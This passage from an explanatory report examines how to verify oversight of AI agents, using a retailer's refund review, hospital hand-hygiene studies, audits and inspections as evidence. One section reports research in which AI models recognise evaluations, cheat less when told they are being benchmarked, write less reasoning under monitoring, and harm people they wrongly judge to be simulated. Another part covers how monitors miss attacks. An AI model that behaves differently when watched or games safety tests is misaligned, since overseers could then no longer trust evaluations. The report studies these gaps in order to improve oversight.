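Here p is the measured share (0.40), n is the number of planted refunds (60), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 29% to 53%. Subtracting both ends from the stated 95% puts the gap between 42 and 66 points, so chance can't explain it.

Refuting an exaggerated claim takes far fewer planted refunds than confirming an accurate one. If the retailer had planted only 20 and reviewers had caught eight, the interval would run from 22% to 61%, well below the 95% that managers predicted. But if reviewers had caught 57 of 60, exactly the predicted rate, the true rate could still plausibly be as low as 86%.

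The interval also assumes that the 60 results are independent, which they may not be. Suppose three reviewers handled 20 planted refunds each and caught 18, four and two. The retailer would learn that one reviewer is careful and two are not, but three other reviewers on the next shift could produce a very different total. Spreading the planted refunds over many reviewers and shifts makes the result more reliable.

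The 36 misses are worth sorting by cause. If four of them went out without a reviewer's approval and reviewers approved the other 32, fixing the software so that no refund can skip the queue would catch at most four. To explain the other 32, the company would have to examine the conditions under which people review refunds.

### Making planted errors realistic

A seeded test measures how well a check catches the errors someone thought to plant. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of refunds for the wrong amount but only 20% of those that break the returns policy. With 20 wrong amounts and 40 policy violations, they would catch 24 of the 60 errors, which is the 40% above. With 40 wrong amounts and 20 policy violations, the same reviewers would catch 36 of 60, or 60%. To measure the reviewers' real detection rate, the retailer has to plant the two kinds of error in the proportions in which they occur,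 or reweight the results to match.

The choice of test cases affects automated checks at least as much. In UK AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), an AI monitor tested on fabricated records of agents doing harm missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on the method used to generate them. A company could therefore honestly report a miss rate of 0.2% for a monitor that misses many more attacks of another kind. The institute says nobody has yet solved the problem of showing that fabricated attacks represent what agents would do in deployment.

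Rechecking genuine refunds avoids this problem but takes far longer. If 2% of refunds above $500 are wrong, an expert would have to recheck about 3,000 to find 60 wrong ones, which would take 500 hours at ten minutes each. A faster compromise is to plant disguised copies of past mistakes and recheck a few hundred randomly chosen approvals for kinds of mistake that nobody has noticed yet. Past mistakes alone are a biased sample because the company knows only about those that somebody caught.

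OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a similar combination. The company tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal traffic.

Planted errors should also stay rare. If 60 of the 3,000 refunds in the retailer's queue are already wrong, planting 60 more raises the share of wrong ones from 2% to about 4%. Planting them all in one afternoon would alert the reviewers, who would then catch more errors than usual.

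### Estimating how many agents nobody has listed

A company can't test its register of agents by planting ones it has forgotten, so it needs another method. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose the retailer's register holds 120 agents, a scan of the company network finds 90, and 60 appear on both lists. The scan found half of the registered agents (60 of 120). If it also found half of the unregistered ones, then the 90 agents it found are half of the total, which must be 180. As a formula:

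N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m = 120 × 90 ÷ 60 = 180

The total number of agents can be estimated from the lengths of two lists and the number of agents that appear on both. If the estimated total is 180 and the register lists 120 of them, the register covers two thirds. If company policy says that the register lists every agent, the gap is 33 percentage points.

| | Scan found | Scan missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
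| **On the register** | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| **Not on the register** | 30 | 30 (estimated) | 60 (estimated) |
| **Total** | 90 | 90 (estimated) | 180 (estimated) |

Merging the lists would give 150 agents and miss the estimated 30 that are on neither list. A standard formula gives a 95% interval of about 161 to 198 for the total, so the register covers between 61% and 74% of the agents if the method's assumptions hold.

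The most important assumption is that the lists are independent, meaning that being on the register makes an agent neither more nor less likely to appear in the scan. But the same agents are often easy to find by both methods. An agent that the IT department installed on a company server will probably be on both lists, while one that a salesperson runs from a personal account may be on neither. This makes the overlap too large, so the estimated total is too low and the register looks more complete than it is. If the retailer has another 60 agents on outside servers that neither method can find, the true total is 240 and the register covers only half, but the formula still gives 180.

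The estimate is instead too high if the two lists tend to include different agents. Suppose there are actually 180 agents, but the security team concentrated its scan on departments that rarely register theirs, so only 45 agents appear on both lists. The estimate rises to 240, which makes the register look less complete than it is.

Poor records can also inflate the estimate. If the scan finds a registered agent under another name and nobody matches the two, the overlap is undercounted. Retired agents left on the register inflate the estimate too, because no scan can find them. If 20 of the 120 registered agents no longer exist, the estimate should be 100 × 90 ÷ 60, or 150. The company should check that registered agents are still running and compile both lists at about the same time.

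Only one of the lists has to be a fair sample. If the retailer picks teams at random and searches their systems thoroughly, the share of discovered agents that are registered estimates the register's coverage, even if staff compiled it haphazardly. At the IRS, auditors could have searched a random sample of contracting documents for AI tools and checked how many of those tools were in the inventory.

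### What hand hygiene shows about being watched

Hospitals have spent decades measuring whether staff clean their hands when they should, and their results depend heavily on who is watching. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* (Casaroto, Generoso and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2009 project in which hospitals had reported 85% compliance from direct observation, while more accurate methods gave 48%.

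A hand hygiene study in two intensive care rooms at a private hospital in São Paulo used infrared cameras to detect when staff touched a patient or equipment, and dispenser sensors to record when they used alcohol rub. In the second half of 2020, the system recorded 70.6% compliance while human observers were present and 40.3% while they were not. The observers recorded 64.7%, roughly matching the system's figure for the same periods. But the system counted only 490 opportunities for hand hygiene in the observed periods, compared with 26,421 in the unobserved periods.

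The researchers attribute the drop to the *Hawthorne effect*, in which people change their behavior because they know someone is observing them. But the staff apparently never learned that the observers were auditing hand hygiene. The observers were physicians in uniform who, if asked, said they were looking for problems to correct in the unit. Staff may have guessed the real purpose, or they may have been more careful around any visiting doctor. The short observed sessions may also have differed from the rest of the day and night, and the cameras didn't run continuously until September. Whatever the explanation, 15 minutes of observation a day was a poor guide to what staff did during the other hours.

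A larger study compared open with covert observation. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*, trained 38 open observers, mostly nurses, and 93 covert ones, mostly medical students, at a hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan. The students memorized what they saw as short codes and wrote them down later. The researchers then matched 3,047 pairs of observations by department, occupation, location and time:

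| Group | Open observation | Covert observation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 78.2% | 54.6% | 23.6 |
| Nurses | 84.2% | 54.2% | 30.0 |
| Physicians | 67.9% | 57.4% | 10.5 |
| Intensive care units | 80.6% | 69.2% | 11.4 |
| Outpatient clinics | 64.7% | 24.1% | 40.6 |

Nurses improved nearly three times as much as physicians under open observation, so the hospital could not correct its open results by subtracting about 24 points from every group. Physicians scored 16 points below nurses under open observation but slightly above them under covert observation. A hospital that relied on the open results would have sent physicians for training but not nurses. The differences may not all come from changed behavior, because the nurses and medical students who served as observers could judge the same action differently, although their training was nearly identical.

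Measured compliance also seems to depend on the observer's relationship to the people being observed. *Compliance of Health Care Workers with Hand Hygiene Practices* (Pan, Tien and colleagues, 2013) compared three kinds of observer at a Taipei hospital. Covert medical students recorded 44.1% compliance, infection control nurses 74.4%, and "ambassadors" who worked on the ward they were assessing 94.1%. Some of the difference comes from whom they watched, since 72% of the students' observations were of doctors and 71% of the infection control nurses' were of nurses. The students still recorded lower compliance within each profession.

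Differences in skill may also have contributed. On a test after training, the students averaged 100 out of 100, the infection control nurses 70, and the ambassadors 72. But the nurses and ambassadors reported rates 20 points apart despite similar scores, which suggests that the ambassadors were reluctant to mark down their own colleagues. The nurses also recorded a significant improvement over the year, even though the hospital's use of hand-cleaning products didn't change significantly.

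Counting how often people do something can also hide how badly they do it. *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting* (Tartari, Bellissimo-Rodrigues and colleagues, 2024) cites a Basel study in which staff cleaned their hands at 93.2% of opportunities but followed the World Health Organization's six-step technique only 8.5% of the time. The retailer's 94% click rate has the same weakness as the 93.2% figure.

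### What the professional guidance recommends

US infection control societies now advise against using open observation to estimate routine compliance because the Hawthorne effect distorts the results too much (Glowicz, Landon and colleagues, 2023, *SHEA/IDSA/APIC Practice Recommendation*). They still recommend it for checking technique and correcting lapses on the spot, particularly during high-risk procedures such as inserting a central line (a tube into a large vein).

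Glowicz and colleagues regard covert observation as less biased but imperfect, because staff may recognize the observer and observers may visit some shifts too often. To limit these problems, they suggest unannounced visits of up to 15 minutes, at random times, by people the staff don't know. Automated systems cover every shift and record far more opportunities, but their accuracy varies and nobody has established the best way to validate them. Glowicz and colleagues doubt that any single method can meet all of a hospital's needs.

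An international group of 42 experts that met in Geneva in 2023 favored direct observation more. Tartari and colleagues call it the standard of care and treat automated systems as a supplement, partly because a trained person can monitor all five of the moments when staff should clean their hands. Automated systems often can't tell some of these moments apart, and a review by Geneva's university hospitals found that only 10% of the relevant studies gave any data on the systems' accuracy. The group also accepts that the Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behavior because they are being watched, is a significant bias. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether this bias is worse than the errors automated systems may make.

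The retailer could use an announced test to measure how well reviewers can spot wrong refunds, and an unannounced one to measure how many they catch in ordinary work. If reviewers caught 85% of planted refunds during an announced audit and 40% in an ordinary month, they evidently know how to recognize wrong refunds but usually lack the time or a reason to look. If they caught 45% and 40%, they probably lack the evidence or training to recognize them, and watching reviewers more closely would achieve little.

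### Choosing a method

The methods differ in what they can establish about the refund review:

| Method | What it can prove | Cost | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | What people believe, or are willing to say | Very low | Staff need anonymity to answer safely |
| Document review | That a rule or procedure exists | Low | Few concerns |
| Log analysis | That someone clicked, when, and how quickly | Low if the logs are good | Can become surveillance of individuals |
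| Open observation | What reviewers do while someone watches | Many hours of an observer's time | Staff know about it and can object |
| Covert observation | What reviewers usually do, if they don't notice | Many hours, plus training and secrecy | Conceals the purpose from staff |
| Seeded test | What share of planted errors reviewers catch | Preparing realistic cases and safeguards | Deceives staff, and could cause harm if a safeguard fails |

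Methods that take little effort can still refute a claim of oversight. If the logs show that a reviewer approved 40 refunds in three minutes, the reviewer can't have checked them properly, and a planted test would add little. Logs are much worse at confirming a claim, because time spent on a refund doesn't prove that anyone read the request.

Observation is inefficient for rare errors. If a wrong refund occurs about every 100 minutes, an observer would need to watch for about 100 hours to see 60 wrong refunds, and would also have to know which ones were wrong. A seeded test solves both problems because the company plants the wrong refunds itself and knows in advance which ones the reviewer should refuse.

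Covert observation and seeded tests both involve deception, but a company can limit it by telling reviewers that planted refunds will appear throughout the year, without saying when. Reviewers may then be more careful all year, which doesn't bias the results as long as the tests continue. The company should also report results by team and not use them to punish individuals. Pan and colleagues did not identify the staff they observed, and Glowicz and colleagues warn that badly run monitoring can lead to bullying of the people who collect the data.

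Whoever runs the test should have nothing to gain from a good result. Hospital ambassadors assessed their own wards generously, and pollution auditors have filed false reports for the companies that paid them.

### When the agent recognizes the test

Testing an agent poses an extra problem because the model may recognize that it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes in one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4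 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. OpenAI found in its own tests that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as often as US models do.

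The 96% measures how often the model considered the possibility, not how often it behaved differently as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this distinction about Anthropic's own figures. In 43% of automated audits of Mythos 5.2, a judge model concluded that awareness of a test had influenced one of Mythos's substantive choices. But cheema says Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much.

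Other evidence suggests that the effect can go in either direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. With the same sentence, the earlier Fable 5.1's cheating rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative because the experiment took a couple of days and the comparison covers a single environment.

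A company that saw only the 7% would overestimate how well the model behaves. But tests can also make agents look worse than they are. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in similar real use, and all six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its performance, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was right or wrong. For example, an agent that thinks a test is about finishing the task might ignore a warning that it would respect in real use. This effect may also explain peralice's result, since the added sentence told the model that the benchmark measured its behavior.

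A company therefore can't correct for test recognition by subtracting a fixed amount, just as a hospital can't subtract 24 points from every ward. The company can instead compare the agent's behavior in tests with its behavior in similar real cases, as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits, because each has limits.

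Bad behavior in a test is still informative. After the UK institute's July incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it attacked were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. The paper recommends treating such conduct as important evidence of a failure even when the model seems to believe that nothing is real, since a model can also wrongly decide that a real person is simulated and harm them.

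Testing the overseers avoids most of this problem. When the retailer adds a wrong refund to the review queue, the agent plays no part, so the measured 40% is valid whether or not the agent can recognize tests. The same is true when an engineer uses the agent's key to attempt a forbidden payment and checks whether the system blocks it.

Either test measures only how well the check works. A retailer whose reviewers catch 40% of planted incorrect refunds still doesn't know how often its agent issues incorrect ones, and needs to recheck real refunds to find out. Sending the agent invented complaints would test its behavior directly, but the agent might detect that the customers have no order history and handle their complaints more carefully than usual.

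If the retailer replaces the reviewers with an AI classifier, the problem returns, because the classifier is also a model and might recognize a planted case. The retailer could reduce this risk by copying genuine refunds and changing only the detail that makes them wrong. It could also mix the altered copies with unaltered ones and ask a separate model to guess which were altered. If that model guesses no better than chance, the classifier probably can't tell them apart either.

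## Outside audits, inspections and signed statements of control

A company may overstate its control over its AI agents because a strong statement can win business even if the checks behind it are weak. Customers, insurers and regulators read the company's statements but seldom see the checks at work. Other sectors have responded to this problem by sending in outside auditors or inspectors, or by making directors sign a statement about their company's controls.

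### How a check can last without working

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations adopt many of their formal structures to look legitimate. People expect a well-run hospital or company to have certain departments, policies and committees. An organization that has them can more easily get money, staff and official approval, whether or not they improve its work. General rules also fit particular jobs badly, so following them closely can get in the way of the work. Organizations therefore tend to display the structure but carry on their daily work separately, which is called *decoupling*. They avoid close inspection because it would expose the separation, and people assume in good faith that everyone is doing their job.

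The retailer's rule that someone reviews every refund above $500 could satisfy a payment processor's questionnaire for years, even if reviewers rush through forty prompts in a morning. This can happen without anyone lying, because the compliance manager knows the rule exists and the reviewers know how they work, but they have little reason to discuss it with each other.

Meyer and Rowan's argument is theoretical, and a company with decoupled checks can look just like one with overconfident managers. One way to tell the two explanations apart is to change who pays the person making the statements. This should have a large effect on false statements if they come from incentives, but little effect if they are honest mistakes. An experiment in India tested this on pollution auditors.

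### The pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The scheme had safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

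Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to compare this system with a new one (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system for two years and left the other 240 in the old one. To check the auditors' accuracy, they used *back-checks*, which are independent repeat measurements of a sample of cases an auditor has already reported on. Staff from engineering colleges arrived unannounced and measured the same pollutants at the same places.

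Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (fine particles, here from boiler chimneys), but the back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors therefore caught at most 7 of every 59 violators, or 12%. They also reported that 73% of plants were just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the back-checks found 19% in that range.

Auditors probably made up many of their readings. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical plant in the study cost around 40,000. Some auditors may therefore not have known how much a plant polluted, because they never measured it. They resemble managers who avoid testing a check they suspect would fail.

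Under the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random and paid all auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, and auditors knew this could happen but not when. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy as measured by the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

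| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. Better auditors joining the new system therefore can't explain the improvement. The difference is strong evidence that incentives caused much of the false reporting, although some remained.

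About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, a 28% reduction according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

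The reduction came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Accurate reports probably affected the worst polluters most because the regulator was much more likely to penalize them. It threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases when a plant's pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when a plant exceeded the limit by less than half.

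The experiment can't show how much each part of the new system contributed, because every plant in the system received all the parts and the sample was too small to test them separately. Reported pollution rose sharply at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. This timing suggests the bonus had some effect, but something else could have changed at the same time.

The parts of the reform also seem to depend on each other, so an organization that copied only the cheapest one could not expect the same results. Back-checks do little if an auditor still needs a reputation for leniency to be rehired. Random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, and auditors could take a higher fee without doing the measurements if nobody checked their work. Gujarat's government adopted the reforms in January 2015. The experiment lasted two years, so it can't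 show whether auditors and back-checkers would eventually start to collude.

The equivalent for AI agents is an auditor that the retailer neither picks nor pays. A regulator, insurer or payment network could keep a list of qualified auditors, assign them at random and pay them from a levy on companies that run such agents. The auditor would need to read the logs, customers' messages and order data, and to plant test refunds in the live review queue.

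A second team would then recheck part of the auditor's work. This should be easier than in Gujarat because logged refunds don't change from day to day as a factory's emissions do. Suppose an auditor claims to have checked 300 approved refunds and found none wrong, and the second team rechecks 60 of them. If 10% of the refunds were wrong, the chance that all 60 would be correct is about 0.2% (0.9⁶⁰). Even if the second team looked at only one audit in five, an auditor who invented results for ten clients would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one of those audits rechecked.

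### Random workplace inspections

It is hard to tell whether inspections work, because inspectors often visit a workplace after a serious accident. Injuries usually fall after a sudden rise anyway, so an inspection can look effective when it has done nothing. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random, which happened to avoid this problem.

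Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more (8.3% to 51.3%). They found no harm to employment, sales or firms' survival, but could not rule out a sales loss of up to about 8%.

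They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, not from the logs that employers keep for the regulator. Inspectors often tell employers to keep better records, which can make injuries seem to rise. In testimony to Congress, Levine gave an example from the late 1980s, when the federal regulator, OSHA, fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. The injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled.

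A larger trial of federal inspections found a smaller effect. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, the trial covered 13,251 workplaces, and those chosen for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. The estimate was 4% for workplaces that were actually inspected. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), the same three researchers put the effect of each federal inspection at 9% over five years. The longer period may explain some of the difference. The 4% estimate also doesn't account for the 24% of workplaces that were not chosen but were later inspected anyway, and those inspections would make the effect look smaller.

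Inspections had less success in Gujarat. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a companion report on the same project, gives preliminary results from a separate part of the experiment that raised government inspections from about two to four a year. Plants received more citations but did not significantly reduce their pollution. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from a penalty. An inspection probably changes little unless the faults it finds have consequences.

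A regulator could use a similar lottery to choose which companies with AI agents to inspect. The public would pay for the inspectors, and companies would have no say in who came. At the retailer, an inspector could plant wrong refunds, use the agent's key to attempt a forbidden payment, and time how long staff took to stop the agent. The inspector would need legal authority to enter the company's systems.

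To find out whether the visits helped, outsiders would need to recheck a random sample of refunds at both inspected and uninspected companies. The retailer's own count of wrong refunds would be unreliable, because more alert reviewers could push it up even as fewer wrong refunds went out. The comparison would still miss any improvement that companies made because they feared an inspection. The California study did not measure that effect either.

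### US reports on financial controls

After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404 requires managers of public companies to assess every year whether their controls over financial reporting work. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also test the controls and give an opinion. Many of these controls resemble a refund review, in that one person checks another's work before money moves or a figure enters the accounts.

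Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that later corrected their accounts and that had weak controls when the errors occurred. Only 32.4% had reported a weakness at the time. The others had reported effective controls, and their auditors had agreed. The share that reported a weakness also fell over the years.

Companies were less likely to report a weakness if they needed outside capital or paid their auditors more for non-audit services. This is what one would expect if incentives affected the reports, but these incentives were not randomly assigned. The sample also includes only companies whose weaknesses led to errors that someone found, so the 32.4% may not apply to other companies.

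In a later study by Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu, 134 of 659 companies that corrected their accounts had warned of weak controls beforehand, according to the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*. Another 314 admitted to weak controls only when they made the correction, so about 30% of the companies that ever acknowledged a weakness did so before the correction.

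The companies that had given a warning were afterward 5% to 10% more likely to face a class-action lawsuit and 15% to 26% more likely to replace their top management. The researchers think a warning makes it hard for managers to claim later that they did not know about the problem. If so, managers have a reason not to look for weaknesses, as well as a reason not to report them.

Outside auditors find problems that managers miss. Bentley University's *The Value of Auditor Testing of Internal Controls* reports a study by Jean Bedard and Lynford Graham in which auditors, not managers, had detected 72% of the control deficiencies in a sample from 2004 and 2005. Managers often rated the deficiencies they found as less severe than the auditors did. The requirement to test controls was new in those years, so managers may have improved with practice. Accounting Today's *Internal control weaknesses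 correlate with financial fraud* reports that auditors had disclosed serious weaknesses before almost 30% of the frauds that later came to light. Most of their warnings were not followed by a known fraud.

The evidence on exempting smaller companies from the outside audit is mixed. *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimated that the exemption saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. It also estimated that exempt companies that failed to fix unreported weaknesses lost $719 million in operating performance, and that investors learned late of weaknesses that would have lowered companies' market value by $935 million. The same researchers estimated that about 9.3% of the exempt companies that claimed effective controls were misreporting, according to freewritings.law's *Section 404b auditor attestation real costs* (2018).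 However, *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit* (McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues) found no evidence that controls or accounts got worse after a later exemption for companies with low revenue.

A similar law for AI agents would require the retailer's managers to publish the review's catch rate and explain how they measured it. An auditor would then repeat the test instead of reading the managers' file. Under Section 404 the company still hires and pays the auditor, which leaves the conflict of interest that Gujarat removed. At a minimum, the auditor should not also sell the retailer its agents, monitoring software or advice. The auditor would need access to failed tests and reviewers' complaints, because these show what managers knew when they made their claim.

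Punishing only managers who knew their claim of control was false would reward those who never tested it, so the law would have to require testing. It should also treat a company that reports and fixes a weakness no worse than one that stays silent.

### The UK board declaration

Under Provision 29 of the UK's 2024 Corporate Governance Code, a company's board declares in the annual report whether the company's most important controls, called "material controls", were effective on the balance sheet date, and describes any that were not. The provision covers operational and compliance controls as well as financial ones, so it could include controls over AI agents. It applies to financial years starting on or after January 1, 2026.

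The first declarations are due in 2027, so nobody can yet compare them with how well the controls worked. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which is responsible for the Code, examined companies' preparations in 2025 and found that more than half of its sample mentioned the new provision (FRC, 2025). Grant Thornton's *Provision 29* is less encouraging, reporting that 45% of companies in a 2025 review only partially met the provision's spirit. In a press release, Grant Thornton also said that only 1% had given the necessary detail ahead of time. No company had to report early, so the 1% is not evidence that the others had weak controls. Grant Thornton, an accounting firm, also stands to gain if companies seek help.

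A board can comply with Provision 29 without giving outsiders much to check. The FRC's *Provision 29 Mythbuster* explains that companies choose which controls are material (most seem to have identified between 30 and 50) and don't have to list them or describe how they tested them. Companies also decide whether to use an outside auditor. If a control failed during the year but worked again by the balance sheet date, the board doesn't have to report the failure unless it was already public. The board also doesn't have to revise its declaration if a problem emerges later.

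The Code also lets companies depart from its provisions. In the first review of reporting under the 2024 Code, the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026) found that 39 of 100 companies had departed from at least one provision.

Declaring controls effective on a fixed date is particularly weak for AI agents because the agents can change soon afterward. A board could accurately declare the refund review effective on December 31, and the retailer could replace the model behind its agent on January 2. Directors also learn nothing new about the review by signing a declaration, although knowing they will have to sign may lead them to ask for more information.

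A useful declaration about agents would give a checkable result, such as "on December 31, reviewers refused 24 of 60 planted wrong refunds above $500". It should name the model in use, and the retailer should repeat the test when the model changes. Someone the board did not choose would re-measure a few of the declared controls each year, with access to the live review queue and the board's papers.

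### Cost, secrecy and the shortage of auditors

Companies will object to the cost. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year companies in its sample lost their exemption from the outside audit of controls. A bill that size could easily exceed what a small retailer saves by using an agent.

Other schemes cost much less. The federal safety inspections cost the government about $3,400 each, and the Gujarat reforms cost about $1,300 per plant. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the benefit in Gujarat at $7,300 per plant, but this depends on strong assumptions about the damage from pollution and omits some of the plants' costs. If an audit of an agent costs $50,000 and a lottery selects one company in 20 each year, the average annual cost is $2,500 per company. Nobody has measured how much harm such audits would prevent, so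 it is unknown whether they are worth the cost.

Companies also have good reasons for secrecy. An auditor who reads the refund logs will see customers' private data, and a public report that reviewers miss 60% of wrong refunds could attract fraudsters. UK companies raised a similar worry about declaring their cyber security controls. The FRC replied that boards should explain how they checked the controls and what they concluded, without giving technical details. This protects the company but makes its declaration harder to verify. It might be better to give the auditor full access under a duty of confidentiality and send the complete results to the regulator. The company would then have a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, to fix the problem before the catch rate became public.

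The shortage of qualified auditors, which APRA noticed even inside large financial institutions, is harder to solve. Better pay may help. In Gujarat, once the fee covered the cost of the work, more auditors wanted to join the new system than it had room for. But Gujarat already had dozens of audit firms that knew how to measure pollution, and higher fees can't quickly create experts in AI agents.

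Much of the work doesn't require such experts, however. Someone who knows the returns policy can recheck refunds, which leaves specialists free to test the limits on an agent's access. Regulators could also send the specialists where they would do the most good. Better targeting could have prevented up to twice as many injuries, according to estimates in the study of federal safety inspections. That study drew on years of injury records, but regulators have nothing comparable for AI agents, so the first inspections would probably have to be random.

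## Supervision, feedback and reporting within the organization

If a lottery selects one company in 20 for inspection each year, the retailer could go decades without an inspection. But its team leaders talk to reviewers every day, and reviewers learn from them whether the company cares more about preventing wrong refunds or shortening the queue.

### Feedback to supervisors

Careful work has immediate drawbacks, and its benefit is usually invisible. Earplugs are uncomfortable as soon as a worker puts them in, and a reviewer who checks a refund properly falls behind at once, but nobody notices the injury or loss that didn't happen. Dov Zohar, who developed the safety climate questionnaire, reasoned that a supervisor's attention could offset these drawbacks because it is prompt and workers value it.

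Zohar (2002) tested this idea in *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* by giving supervisors weekly feedback. Researchers asked workers about their most recent exchange with their supervisor, then told the supervisor how often safety had come up. Section managers saw the same figures and used them to communicate that safety had priority. In the 18 groups whose supervisors received feedback, the share of exchanges about safety rose from 9% to an average of 58%. Minor injuries fell and safety climate scores improved, while 18 comparison groups showed no change.

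Zohar and Luria (2003), in *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior*, tried a similar method at three companies. Supervisors received feedback every two weeks for three months, and observers recorded workers' behavior until four months after the feedback ended. In an oil refinery's refining section, the share of exchanges about safety rose from about 35% to 70%, and unsafe behavior fell from about 20% to almost zero. At a dairy plant, the share rose from 15% to nearly 50%, but about 30% of the observed behavior was still unsafe. Workers there kept jamming doors open because closing them meant stopping a cart or forklift twice at every doorway.

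*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, notes that none of the three companies had a comparison group. The third company, a food plant, had a new majority owner that was already pushing for better safety. Workers may also have learned what the observers were checking, and people behave better when watched. Zohar and Luria report strong correlations between supervisors' conversations and workers' behavior, but any two things that change steadily over the same months will be correlated. They collected no injury data, and measured safety climate only at the refinery, where it improved.

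In a later and better-designed experiment, *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, Zohar and Polachek (2014) randomly assigned 26 supervisors at a metal construction company to two groups of 13, only one of which received feedback. Students phoned seven to nine workers per team and asked how important safety, speed and teamwork had seemed to be to their supervisor when they last talked. Each supervisor in the feedback group then had two sessions, six weeks apart, to review the results and set goals.

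| Average score | With feedback, before and after | Without feedback, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of safety in the last conversation (1 to 3) | 1.84 → 2.78 | 1.68 → 1.89 |
| Importance of speed in the last conversation (1 to 3) | 2.27 → 1.41 | 2.38 → 2.32 |
| Safety climate (1 to 5) | 3.32 → 3.93 | 3.19 → 3.29 |
| Outside audit of hazards (1 to 10) | 6.01 → 7.79 | 6.23 → 6.09 |

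The audit scores are the most convincing result because the two consultants who gave them did not know which teams had received feedback. A supervisor could improve the first score by mentioning safety more often, but that alone would not remove any hazards.

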